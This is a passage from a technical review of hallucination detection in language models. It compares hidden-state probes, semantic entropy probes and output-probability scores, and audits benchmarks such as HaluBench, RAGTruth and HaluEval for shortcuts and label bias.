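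The raw values overstate how well the probes transfer, because each cell shows the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC. Suppose a probe trained on film trivia has an AUROC of 0.30 on pronoun questions. It ranks the right answer as riskier than the wrong one in 70% of pairs, which is worse than chance, but its cell shows 0.70. That figure is of some interest to a researcher studying the model, since a reversed ranking means that the direction is related to correctness on the new dataset. It doesn't help someone running the detector, who would need marked answers from the new dataset to know that the scores should be reversed. The rule also raises the results of probes that perform at chance, since values below 0.5 become values above it, but this adds only about 0.02 on average on a test set of 650 answers, like the maths one.

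The second heatmap subtracts the AUROC of a logit-based score on the same test dataset from the probe's AUROC, which is a much stricter standard. For Mistral-7b-instruct, the best output-based scores had AUROCs of 0.59 on Winobias, 0.75 on TriviaQA and about 0.87 on IMDB. A probe trained on another dataset with an AUROC of 0.70 on all three would be 0.11 ahead on Winobias, 0.05 behind on TriviaQA and about 0.17 behind on IMDB.

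After the subtraction, most datasets show little or no meaningful transfer. Orgad and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent transfer reflects information also available in the model's output, and that the model has no universal internal signal for truthfulness. In their reading, a model has several such signals, each tied to a skill such as recalling facts or judging sentiment, and a probe transfers only between tasks that need similar skills.

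The subtraction supports the practical part of that conclusion better than the part about the model's internals. Two detectors can have the same AUROC and still catch different errors, so a probe trained on another dataset might be using information other than the logits even if it only matches their AUROC. But a user choosing between the probe and the logits would have little reason to train the probe.

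### The claim of a general truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023) argue in *The Geometry of Truth* for a signal that is the same across subjects. Their linear probe separated hidden states for short true and false statements along one direction, and this "truth direction" carried over from one topic to another. A difference-of-means probe, which subtracts the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones, also worked well. This method fits no weights, so it has fewer ways to overfit to quirks of the training data. Altering hidden states along the direction changed how the model treated statements, which suggests that the model uses the direction.

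Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argued that truth probes fail on negated statements. Bürger and colleagues replied in *Truth is Universal* (2024) that two directions together can handle negation, though one alone does not. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a probe could detect a model's falsehoods in any domain if a general truth direction exists.

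The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. Researchers wrote the statements in these datasets, and the model only read them. A capable model has the knowledge to recognize that "The city of Paris is in Germany" is false. When a model writes a wrong answer itself, it often lacks the fact that would reveal the error. A direction for "false according to what the model has learned" could work on every topic and still miss most of those errors. A general truth direction could therefore exist even though error detectors transfer badly.

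Direct tests on models' own answers give mixed results. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, report that linear classifiers trained on different tasks have little in common and fail to transfer. *No Answer Needed* (2025) found more transfer, using probes that run on the question before the model answers. These are the AUROCs of probes trained on TriviaQA:

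| Test dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.758 | 0.796 |
| Cities | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.880 |
| Arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.837 | 0.782 |
| Notable people | 0.708 | 0.800 | 0.760 |
| Medals | 0.770 | 0.586 | 0.645 |
| GSM8K | 0.499 | 0.601 | 0.579 |

The probes do at least as well on questions about cities and arithmetic as on trivia. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, they do little better than chance. The arithmetic results rule out mathematics itself as the obstacle. Perhaps a sum with large numbers looks hard from the start, while the difficulty of a word problem only emerges as the model works through it, so a probe that runs before the first step would miss it.

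For Qwen, the same table includes an "assessor", a predictor that does not use the model's hidden states. It beat the probe on TriviaQA, the dataset it was trained on, by 0.807 to 0.758, but scored only 0.400 on arithmetic, where the probe scored 0.837. This is some of the better evidence that hidden states contain a signal that transfers to other datasets.

*No Answer Needed* also measured the angles between probes trained on different datasets. The directions from its smaller datasets were mostly at right angles, except those for cities and notable people, which were closer to each other and to the trivia direction. The paper interprets this as evidence that some probes learn cues specific to one dataset.

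The angle between two probes' directions is weaker evidence than their transfer scores, however. Suppose two entries of a hidden state rise and fall together. A probe that puts all its weight on the first entry is orthogonal to one that puts all its weight on the second, yet both make identical predictions on every dataset where the entries move together. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, many of them correlated, so two probes can point in different directions and still agree on most answers.

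### Separating style, subject and dataset

Moving a probe to another dataset changes several things at once, including the questions' style, subject and difficulty, and how the wrong answers were written. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tried to change one at a time. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of American medical licensing questions, and paired each once with its correct answer and once with a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote each of these 1,000 pairs in four registers, producing 4,000 items in textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's abbreviated notes, and casual internet English.

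For each item, the model had to judge whether the answer was medically correct and reply yes or no. The probe used the hidden state at the end of the prompt. As in Azaria and Mitchell's main experiment, the task is to judge someone else's answer, which may be easier or harder than catching the model's own errors.

Mishra and colleagues trained on 400 of the questions in textbook prose and tested on the other 100 in all four registers. For the specialty test, they trained on seven branches of medicine and tested on eight others. For the corpus test, they applied the textbook probe without retraining to MedMCQA, which contains questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The last three columns show the change in AUROC:

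| Model | AUROC on textbook MedQA | New register | New specialty | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.733 | −0.064 | −0.053 | −0.22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.768 | −0.085 | −0.010 | −0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.795 | −0.126 | −0.016 | −0.23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.802 | −0.104 | −0.045 | −0.20 |

The probes performed only slightly worse when the specialty changed, which fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that the direction carries over between topics. They did at least as well on rare diseases as on common ones in every combination of model and register. Performance dropped more when the register changed, and clinical notes were the hardest register for all four models. Training on a mix of all four registers recovered 0.061 of the average loss of 0.095, so much of that loss came from a lack of variety in the training data.

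The probes also worked on 84 questions that members of the public had posted online, at least for the larger models. The AUROC was 0.695 for Qwen and 0.680 for Llama, but only 0.606 and 0.542 for the two Gemma models.

The probes do little better than chance on MedMCQA, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.60. Their AUROC fell by only 0.12 on average on the medical questions in MMLU, a third set of exam questions, so changing the dataset doesn't always hurt performance this much. To find the cause, Mishra and colleagues had 100 MedMCQA questions rewritten as MedQA-style case descriptions, with the answers unchanged. The AUROC barely changed, going from 0.561 to 0.559, which ruled out format. They also found that the effects of specialty and register were too small to explain the drop, even when added together. They suspect the cause is the wrong answer options, which may be more tempting in MedMCQA.

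If so, part of the loss may not be a failure of transfer, because the model itself may take a tempting wrong option for true, and any detector would then struggle. The reverse experiment suggests that this does not explain the whole loss. A probe trained on MedMCQA reached only 0.607 on MedQA, while probes trained on MedQA averaged 0.775 there, so MedQA has a signal that the MedMCQA probe did not detect.

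The contrast between the register and corpus results also depends on how the layer was chosen. In the register test, Mishra and colleagues reported the layer that did best on each register's own test questions, which requires labels from that register. In the corpus test, they kept the layer that had worked best on MedQA. Under other rules for choosing the layer, the register loss ranged from 0.080 to 0.160. All of these values were below the loss on MedMCQA, but the highest was above the loss on MMLU.

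AUROC also doesn't show whether a cut-off chosen for one register will work in another, because it measures only ranking. For one model, the best cut-off on the probe's score ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across registers. A hospital that set its cut-off on textbook questions could flag nearly every clinical note, or none, even if the ranking within each register were good.

### The medical probes against output scores

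Mishra and colleagues also tested three output scores on the four registers. The probe beat token entropy by 0.13 to 0.31. It beat self-consistency, the share of three sampled replies that agree with the model's default reply, by 0.06 to 0.11. P(True), here the probability of "yes" relative to "no", came closest. The probe led it by 0.05 and 0.04 on the two Gemma models, tied with it on Llama and was within 0.01 of it on Qwen.

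The wide margins over entropy and self-consistency are weak evidence for the value of hidden states. Both scores measure how sure a model is of its reply, while the label records whether the supplied answer is right. A model that firmly replies "no" to a wrong answer and "yes" to a right one has judged both correctly, but its entropy is close to zero both times. If the researchers computed these scores from the yes-or-no prompt, as their protocol implies, an AUROC near 0.5 for entropy is unsurprising. P(True) is the fairer baseline because it distinguishes a firm "yes" from a firm "no".

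P(True) also lost less than the probe when the register changed (0.063 against 0.095). Mishra and colleagues argue that the probe keeps one advantage on the larger models, since it needs only a single pass and no generated text. That advantage is slight in this set-up, because the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the first reply token come from the same pass through the model. They also require no training set.

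### Training on semantic entropy instead of correctness

If correctness labels teach a probe too much about one dataset, a different label might help. Kossen and colleagues had this in mind when they introduced semantic entropy probes. Training one takes four steps:

1. The model answers a question by taking the most probable token at each step, and the researchers store a hidden state from this run.
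2. The model gives ten more answers at temperature 1, and the researchers compute the discrete form of semantic entropy from them.
3. A threshold turns each semantic entropy into a label, high or low.
4. Logistic regression learns to predict the label from the stored hidden state.

Training the probe doesn't require labels for whether answers are correct, so any set of questions can be used. Sampling several answers per question is necessary only for training. In use, the probe takes one hidden state and returns the probability that semantic entropy is high, which serves as the risk score.

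The threshold splits the questions into two groups so that the semantic entropies within each group are as similar as possible. It minimizes the sum of the squared distances between each semantic entropy and its group's average. For example, if five questions have semantic entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 1.6 and 2.0, a threshold between 0.5 and 1.6 gives a sum of 0.21, and every other split gives at least 1.25. A simpler rule that puts half the questions in each group worked almost as well.

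Kossen and colleagues tested probes at the last token of the prompt and at the last token of the answer, just before the special token that ends the text. The questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ Open and the biomedical set BioASQ, and the model received them without supporting passages. At the end of short answers, the probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. They did only slightly worse at the end of the prompt.

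Predicting errors is a different matter, and here the rival is a correctness probe trained on the same number of examples (about 2,000 for short answers and 1,000 for answers one sentence long). The figures below are the semantic entropy probe's AUROC minus the correctness probe's, averaged over datasets, with standard errors:

| Model and answer length | Tested on the training dataset | Tested on other datasets |
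|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, short | 0.028 ± 0.014 | 0.105 ± 0.035 |
| Phi-3 Mini, short | 0.021 ± 0.008 | 0.099 ± 0.029 |
| Llama 2 7B, short | −0.005 ± 0.026 | 0.077 ± 0.013 |
| Llama 2 70B, short | 0.013 ± 0.007 | 0.079 ± 0.030 |
| Llama 2 70B, one sentence | −0.019 ± 0.075 | 0.022 ± 0.004 |
| Llama 3 70B, one sentence | −0.020 ± 0.021 | 0.062 ± 0.019 |

On data like their training data, the two kinds of probe perform about equally well, even though only one was trained on answers marked right or wrong. On new datasets, the semantic entropy probe scores higher for every model, by 0.022 to 0.105.

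The paper describes the transfer test in two incompatible ways. A figure caption says the probes were trained on every dataset except the one used for testing, while the main text says they were trained on one dataset and tested on the rest. According to the appendix, the averages above come from probes trained on a single dataset each, and the score for a test dataset is the mean over the probes trained on the others. This is the harder test for a correctness probe, because a probe trained on three datasets might rely less on a cue that works in only one of them. The lead over correctness probes in the table could therefore shrink if those probes were trained on more varied data.

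### Why semantic entropy probes transfer better

Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for why the correctness probe transfers less well than the semantic entropy probe. The first is that semantic entropy is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on the outside world and on a grader that makes mistakes. In support, they found that hidden states predict semantic entropy with a higher AUROC than they predict correctness. The second is that the correctness probe learns cues that work only in its training set. The table fits this second explanation well, since the correctness probe does about as well as the semantic entropy probe until the dataset changes.

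But semantic entropy also has dataset-specific cues. On BioASQ, the probes for Llama 2 7B predicted semantic entropy well even from early layers, which we would expect to contain little information about what the model knows. BioASQ is the only one of the four datasets with many yes-or-no questions. Ten answers to such a question usually have at most two meanings, which limits the semantic entropy to ln 2, or 0.69, compared with 2.30 when all ten differ in meaning. A probe can therefore score highly on BioASQ by recognizing the form of the question.

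Semantic entropy probes also had a particularly large lead on BioASQ in the transfer test for that model. The shortcut does not obviously explain this lead, because a probe trained on the other three datasets would have seen few yes-or-no questions to learn it from. But with only four datasets, one unusual dataset can strongly affect the average.

To check that the probes respond to the model's uncertainty and not to such cues, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B the same TriviaQA questions with and without a passage that contains the answer. With the passage, accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high semantic entropy clustered around 0.9 without the passage and fell with it, although the probe's training data included no passages.

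The questions were the same in both conditions, so a probe that detected only their topic or difficulty would not have changed its estimate. The scores moved in the right direction for the group as a whole, but the experiment doesn't show that they identify the individual questions where the passage failed to help. The 26% is also puzzling, because the paper elsewhere lists this model's accuracy on TriviaQA as 64.8%.

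Changing the probe's input might also improve transfer. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a detector that applies attention across the hidden states of many layers, so researchers don't have to choose one layer in advance. The paper reports that this detector transfers better than both correctness probes and semantic entropy probes.

### Still behind the score it imitates

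In the transfer tests, the semantic entropy probe did worse than three methods that each need ten extra answers per question: semantic entropy itself, P(True), and an entropy computed over the same answers without grouping them by meaning. Kossen and colleagues recommend the probe when generating those answers would take too much compute, and they expect more training data to narrow the gap.

Even a perfect semantic entropy probe would miss the mistakes that the model repeats in every sample, because semantic entropy itself misses them. More training data would not fix this. Correctness probes had their clearest lead on those mistakes in Tan and colleagues' tests, but Tan and colleagues trained and tested them on the same dataset. The transfer results give little reason to expect the full lead to hold on new questions. Semantic entropy probes transfer better, but they only provide an estimate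 of an output score that takes little compute.

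## What audits of the benchmarks found

The comparisons so far depend on datasets and labels that can mislead. If the right and wrong answers in a dataset differ in length, wording or task, a detector can score well by picking up on that difference. Several research groups have looked for such shortcuts in popular benchmarks and found enough to cast doubt on some of the best results for probes.

### Answers the model did not write

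In most of the side-by-side tests, the model answered each question itself. In other tests, researchers supply an answer and the model only reads it, a set-up known as teacher forcing. This saves work because one set of labelled answers can be used for every model. In *HaluEval* (2023), for example, ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated answers, so any other model tested on them reads ChatGPT's mistakes rather than its own.

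Scores based on a model's output probabilities are at a disadvantage when the benchmark supplies the answers instead of having the model write them. A low token probability in the model's own answer means that the model gave real weight to alternatives, but in a supplied answer it may only mean that the writer used words the model would not have chosen. The scores then make correct answers in unusual words look risky and false answers in stock phrases look safe.

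A more basic problem with semantic entropy is that its score does not depend on the supplied answer, because it is computed from ten answers sampled from the model. If a dataset pairs every question with one right and one wrong answer, both get the same score, and AUROC counts the tie as half credit. Across two questions A and B, if the detector correctly ranks the wrong answer to A above the right answer to B, it also incorrectly ranks the right answer to A above the wrong answer to B. The two cases cancel out, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 however well semantic entropy tracks the model's own errors.

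P(True) avoids this problem because its prompt includes the supplied answer, which is consistent with its good results in Mishra and colleagues' medical tests. A probe also avoids it because the supplied answer changes the model's hidden states. But a probe can also learn from its labels how the writer of the wrong answers usually phrases things, which doesn't help it detect a model's own errors.

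### Twenty-two methods on six datasets

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) is the largest of these audits. It tested 22 detection methods on six datasets with Llama 3.3 70B, and a few of the methods on 11 other models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters.

Two of the probes the paper tests are SAPLMA and DRIFT. The paper uses a simplified SAPLMA, a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state at one layer. DRIFT, the paper's own method, averages the hidden states over the response at four layers between 60% and 85% of the way through the model, then takes the difference between each pair of layers. DRIFT trains a logistic regression on these differences and two summary numbers per pair, 49,164 numbers in total.

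They also built a control that has no access to the model. It turns the hallucinated answer and the reference answer into lists of weighted word counts and measures how similar the lists are. If a probe does no better than this control on some dataset, they argue, its score there may reflect wording and not anything about the model's uncertainty. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with the datasets sorted as Hussain and Kantarcioglu sort them:

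| Dataset | Answers | Text control | Average log-probability | Classifier on log-probability features | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Supplied | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| MedHallu | Supplied | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | Supplied | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Legal | Supplied | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| RAGTruth | Generated | – | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
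| HaluBench | Generated | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The raw log-probability barely predicts wrong answers on any of the benchmarks, as expected if the model is mostly processing text it didn't write. On MedHallu, a classifier that doesn't use hidden states beats both probes by about 0.3.

The control uses the reference answer, which no detector has in practice. Its formula also gives one number for each pair of answers, without specifying what score a correct answer gets. A high value shows that wording correlates with labels in a dataset, but not that a particular probe relied on the wording. SAPLMA scores only 0.54 on HaluEval, so a probe does not automatically pick up the cue.

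Hussain and Kantarcioglu reran DRIFT on HaluEval, replacing the supplied answers with answers the model generated itself. DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62, so most of what it had detected was specific to the supplied answers.

### The lead on HaluBench, step by step

On HaluBench, the probes lead the raw log-probability by 0.35, which looks like strong evidence for using hidden states. That lead can be roughly broken down using the classifier on log-probability features, a logistic regression on statistics of the token log-probabilities such as the mean, minimum, variance and slope over the response.

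| Detector | Trained | Uses hidden states | AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | No | No | 0.56 | |
| Classifier on log-probability features | Yes | No | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| SAPLMA or DRIFT | Yes | Yes | 0.91 | 0.15 |

Of the 0.35 gain, 0.20 (57%) is already present before hidden states are added. Someone who compared only the first and last rows would overestimate the contribution of hidden states here by more than a factor of two.

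The 0.20 reflects more than the effect of labels, because the classifier also gets more features than the plain average. An appendix to the paper lists this classifier as needing no labels, which would make the interpretation above wrong. But the classifier is described as a trained logistic regression, which has to be fitted to something, so an error in the appendix seems more likely.

The breakdown also covers only one model. For the other 11, Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared the probes only with SelfCheckGPT, an untrained method that looks for contradictions among ten sampled answers. Across all 12 models, SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.557 on HaluBench, while each of the two probes averaged 0.879. This comparison again doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of using hidden states.

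### Where HaluBench's answers came from

Only 900 of the roughly 15,000 items in HaluBench are ordinary model responses, according to *Lynx* (2024), the paper that introduced it, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat the whole benchmark as freely generated answers. Those 900 come from RAGTruth, and about 10,000 others come from HaluEval. Another 4,000 come from four question-answering datasets on finance, medicine and general reading. Each of the four supplied 500 unaltered reference answers and 500 others that GPT-4o changed slightly so that they contradicted the source text. Llama 3.3 wrote none of the items in the benchmark.

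The figures of 0.56, 0.76 and 0.91 therefore mostly measure how well each method judges supplied answers. In about 14,000 of the items, the right answers are reference answers from existing datasets, and an AI model wrote the wrong ones. A probe could score much better by distinguishing reference answers from AI-written ones. The text control's score of 0.77, close to the log-probability classifier's 0.76, suggests that the wording does help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

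When trained on HaluEval, DRIFT scores 0.725 on HaluBench, the paper's highest transfer result between two different datasets. Such a high score would be expected if two thirds of HaluBench is HaluEval, but odd if one set were supplied and the other freely generated.

Other figures in *PARALLAX* conflict with each other:

- A diagram puts the text control near 0.50 on both of the supposedly generated datasets, while the results table has 0.77 for HaluBench and no value for RAGTruth.
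- The text puts every method on RAGTruth between 0.43 and 0.57. In the table, a classifier on how much the activations vary across ten samples scores 0.78, and another method scores 0.39.
- The transfer table includes DRIFT trained and tested on the same dataset, which ought to reproduce the main results. It has 0.804 for HaluBench instead of 0.91, 0.640 for HaluEval instead of 0.96, and 0.595 for TruthfulQA instead of 0.73.
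- A table meant to verify the highest scores gives DRIFT 0.890 on MedHallu, where the main table has 0.55.
- The stated split leaves 100 HaluBench responses for testing, but the 95% interval for DRIFT (0.889 to 0.938) is less than half as wide as 100 responses would normally produce. Cross-validation over all 500 might explain it.

The third item affects the breakdown most. If 0.804 were the correct figure for DRIFT, its lead over the log-probability classifier would shrink from 0.15 to 0.04. The claim that training accounts for most of the lead would look stronger, but the size of the hidden states' own contribution is uncertain.

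### A shortcut in RAGTruth

Real models wrote RAGTruth's responses, so it doesn't share HaluEval's problem of supplied answers. Its weakness is that it mixes three tasks. Models make far more mistakes when describing a business from structured data than when answering questions from web passages or summarizing news.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested how well a detector could do using the type of response alone. Their naive rule flags every business description and nothing else. On responses from Llama 2 7B, it had an AUROC of 0.712. ReDeEP, the leading method at the time, combines a measure of how much the model attends to the supplied documents with a measure of how much it draws on what it learned in training. It scored 0.733 or 0.746, depending on the version. SAPLMA scored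 0.704 and a semantic entropy probe scored 0.714.

The test set has 150 responses per task from this model. The reported precision figures imply that 123 of the business descriptions contain a hallucination, compared with 52 of the answers and 51 of the summaries. The rule therefore catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated responses (54.4%) and clears 197 of the 224 others (87.9%). Because the rule gives only two different scores, its AUROC is the average of those two shares, 0.712.

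A probe can easily learn this shortcut. The prompts for business descriptions contain JSON, which is full of brackets and quotation marks, and a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state identified these prompts with an AUROC of 1.0.

Scoring each task separately removes the shortcut. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, from a separate run in which SAPLMA's overall score was somewhat higher:

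| Method | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| SAPLMA | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 | 0.749 |
| Logistic regression on one layer | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.795 |

Every method does worse on each task alone than on the mixture of tasks. ReDeEP falls below chance on business descriptions, but that result is rough because only 27 of the descriptions are free of hallucination. A plain linear probe does at least as well as the more elaborate methods throughout.

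Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned the detectors on RAGTruth, then tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. AUROCs over the whole set ranged from 0.48 to 0.55. They conclude that none of the methods generalizes.

The conclusion is better supported for some methods than for others. The logistic regression's AUROCs on questions and summaries match its reported recall to four decimal places, which would happen if the researchers had computed them from yes-or-no predictions instead of the probe's scores. An AUROC computed that way drops to about 0.5 when the cut-off stops working, even if the scores still rank responses well. The effect is clear in another of their classifiers, which flagged every response in five of six transfers between RAGTruth tasks and has a reported AUROC of exactly 0.5 for those five.

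SAPLMA's figures do seem to come from its scores. They average 0.56 within a single RAGTruth task and 0.55 when it moves between tasks. The within-task average was already low, so it had little room to fall.

### Why results on RAGTruth conflict

Rathmayr and colleagues published a far better result on the same benchmark in October 2026. Their best probe scored 0.894 on 2,700 test responses, compared with 0.46 and 0.47 for the two probes in *PARALLAX*. Their probe runs on Qwen2.5 14B, which takes the documents, the question and another model's finished response as input.

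Part of the 0.894 comes from computing one AUROC over all tasks and all the models that wrote responses. GPT-4 hallucinated in 9.3% of its responses and Mistral 7B in 55.8%. Hallucination rates also range from 17.8% to 64.3% across tasks. A probe that detects the task or the model that wrote the response benefits from these differences, as does Dubanowska and colleagues' naive rule. Rathmayr and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.859 across tasks and 0.857 across the six writing models. Holding both task and model constant might lower the AUROC further.

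Pooling therefore explains about 0.04 of the AUROC, and length explains little more. Response length alone has an AUROC of 0.664, but the probe still scored 0.881 among responses of similar length. On responses from Llama 2 7B alone, with the tasks mixed, the probe scored 0.842. The linear probe that Dubanowska and colleagues trained on that model's own hidden states scored 0.795, which may be too low for the reason given above.

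How the probe is built seems to matter more. Rathmayr and colleagues average the hidden states over all tokens of the response at a middle layer. In a trial on 5,000 training responses with the same Qwen model, this scored 0.803, compared with 0.703 for the second-to-last token and 0.522 for the last token of the prompt. Dubanowska and colleagues used the last token, which may have lowered their scores considerably.

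Probes can also overfit. A probe on all 5,120 numbers in Qwen's hidden state ranked its training responses almost perfectly but scored 0.801 on the test set. Compressing the hidden state to 512 numbers first raised this to 0.894, and a well-chosen penalty on large weights worked equally well. These probes were trained on 15,090 labelled responses, while DRIFT had about 400 to fit 49,164 weights.

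Having another model read the response may also help, though the choice of model matters less than one might expect. An observer with 3 billion parameters still reached 0.879. Judging whether a response agrees with a supplied document mainly requires understanding both texts, and the observer need not know the facts itself, so RAGTruth is an easier test for it than trivia would be.

None of this fully explains the results in *PARALLAX*, where nearly every method scored close to chance. A simpler cause may be that RAGTruth's annotators labeled responses from six older models, not from Llama 3.3. If Llama 3.3 was given those responses, it was an observer, much like Qwen. If it generated new ones, as the paper's description of the model responding freely suggests, the annotators' labels do not apply to them and scores of about 0.5 are expected, though the one method that scored 0.78 would need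 another explanation. Either way, the near-chance results are weak evidence that hallucinations in such responses are undetectable.

Rathmayr and colleagues' results can be broken down in the same way as those for HaluBench. They asked the same Qwen model whether any part of the response lacked support, and used the probability of "yes" as a score. This score, which needs no labels, reached 0.728. LettuceDetect, a text classifier that two of Rathmayr's co-authors had earlier trained on RAGTruth's annotations, reached 0.864 without using Qwen's hidden states. The probe reached 0.894, which is 0.166 above the "yes" score but only 0.030 above LettuceDetect (95% interval 0.015 to 0.045).

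The comparison is imperfect. LettuceDetect is a different model and learned from word-by-word annotations, while the probe had one label per response. The test of Qwen used a single untuned prompt, which also gave Llama 3.1 8B an AUROC of 0.418, below chance. Still, labels again seem to account for most of the lead. The probe and the text classifier also catch partly different errors, since averaging their scores gives an AUROC of 0.924.

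The four observers' probes, which had no training on HaluEval, reached AUROCs of 0.837 to 0.943 on its question-answering items, much better than the transfer Dubanowska and colleagues saw. But the text control in *PARALLAX* scores 0.98 on HaluEval, so the wrong answers in that benchmark may be unusually easy to spot. The probes reached only 0.643 to 0.704 on HaluEval's summaries, even though RAGTruth includes summaries.

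### Labels that punish long answers

Labels can distort a comparison even when the model wrote every answer itself. Many studies mark answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap from research on summarization. It finds the longest sequence of words that the response and the reference answer share in the same order, allowing gaps. For the usual version, called F1, the score is

ROUGE-L = 2 × shared words / (words in the response + words in the reference)

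Researchers then count a response as right if the score passes a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5. If the reference is "Hartford", the response "Hartford" scores 1, but "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" scores 2/7 (0.29) and counts as a hallucination at either threshold.

Random errors in marking answers right or wrong would pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any of them. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that when the errors correlate with a detector's scores, they make that detector look better or worse than it is, and more data will not correct this.

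Suppose a model gives 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and half of each group is long. A detector that flags long answers has an AUROC of 0.5. If the marker wrongly rejects 15 of the 25 long right answers, it labels 65 answers wrong, 40 of them long, and 35 right, 10 of them long. The length detector's AUROC rises to 0.66. The AUROC of a detector that flags exactly the answers that are really wrong drops from 1 to 0.88.

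Sequence probability falls with every extra token, which exposes it to this bias. Santilli and colleagues tested eight detection methods using seven ways of marking answers, on four datasets and four models. With word-overlap labels, answer length alone was competitive with uncertainty scores. When a language model marked the answers, length came last. The relative performance of sequence probability, perplexity and probes also changed a great deal with the marking method. Four annotators each marked 450 answers, and language-model judges agreed with them better than the other marking methods did.

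The perplexity figures in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) show how far a single score can move. These are AUROCs for the same answers to real Google queries by Mistral 7B, first with ROUGE-L labels and then with labels from GPT-4o mini:

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |

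EigenScore measures how much the hidden states vary across several sampled answers, without training on labels. It scores best when answers are graded with ROUGE-L, but semantic entropy scores best when the judge grades them. The paper reports a 45.9% fall in perplexity's score, but calculates this relative to the lower score. Relative to the original score of 0.852, the fall is 31%.

Not every model shows such a drop. For Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity's average score over three datasets was 0.715 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.725 with the judge's labels. With five worked examples in the prompt, which encourage short answers, the averages were 0.783 and 0.784. For Mistral, perplexity's score still fell by 0.16 with the same prompting when the judge's labels replaced ROUGE-L's.

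Wrong answers tend to be longer even by the judge's labels, so length carries some information about correctness. With the five examples, the average length of Mistral's sampled answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.635 for perplexity. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so much of what it detects may be length.

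When probes are compared with output scores, the direction of the bias depends on the score. Labels that penalize long answers favor sequence probability, but they can put perplexity at a disadvantage because predictable filler words lower the perplexity of long answers. A probe trained on those labels can learn to detect length along with real errors, and if researchers grade it with the same labels, both raise its score. Orgad and colleagues' rule is less prone to this bias because it checks only whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the response.

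Labels can still be unreliable when a language model marks the answers, because they depend on what it is prompted to judge. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared automatic labels with human ones for 900 answers by three small models. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people who labelled the same third of the answers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.81.

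Seven language-model judges each received two kinds of prompt. One asked whether the reference answer supported everything in the response. The other told the judge to object only to contradictions and false details. With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of Mistral 7B's 300 answers that the human annotator had accepted, and its kappa was 0.02. With the second, it wrongly rejected 40 and its kappa was 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa changed much less, from 0.69 to 0.71 on the same answers. A stronger judge can still wrongly reject many answers under the first prompt.

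The rejected answers were often correct but added a true detail that cannot be checked against a short reference. When Valjakka and colleagues cut such details from a set of answers, the share of acceptable answers that the judge rejected under the first prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. ROUGE-L agreed only moderately with the human labels (kappa of 0.35 to 0.47), at thresholds between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the 0.3 and 0.5 that most studies use.

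## Whether hidden states add to output scores and question difficulty

Anyone with access to a model's hidden states can also get its token probabilities with almost no extra computation, so few people have to choose between detectors based on one or the other. A test of how much hidden states improve predictions when added to the scores already available is therefore more useful than a test of which detector is better alone.

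### The nested test

Researchers can measure this by training two classifiers on the same labelled answers. A baseline classifier takes output scores and simple features, such as the length of the answer. A joint classifier takes all of those inputs plus the hidden states. Both then score answers to held-out questions, and the difference is the added value:

added value = AUROC of the joint classifier − AUROC of the baseline classifier

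Statisticians call such models nested, because the joint classifier has every input that the baseline has.

Comparing a probe with an output score can understate or overstate how much the probe adds to that score. Suppose each has an AUROC of 0.76. If they rank the answers identically, combining them doesn't improve the AUROC. If they provide independent evidence, combining them raises it to about 0.84, assuming normally distributed scores. A probe can also outperform a weak output score by a wide margin but add little once the baseline includes a few easily computed features.

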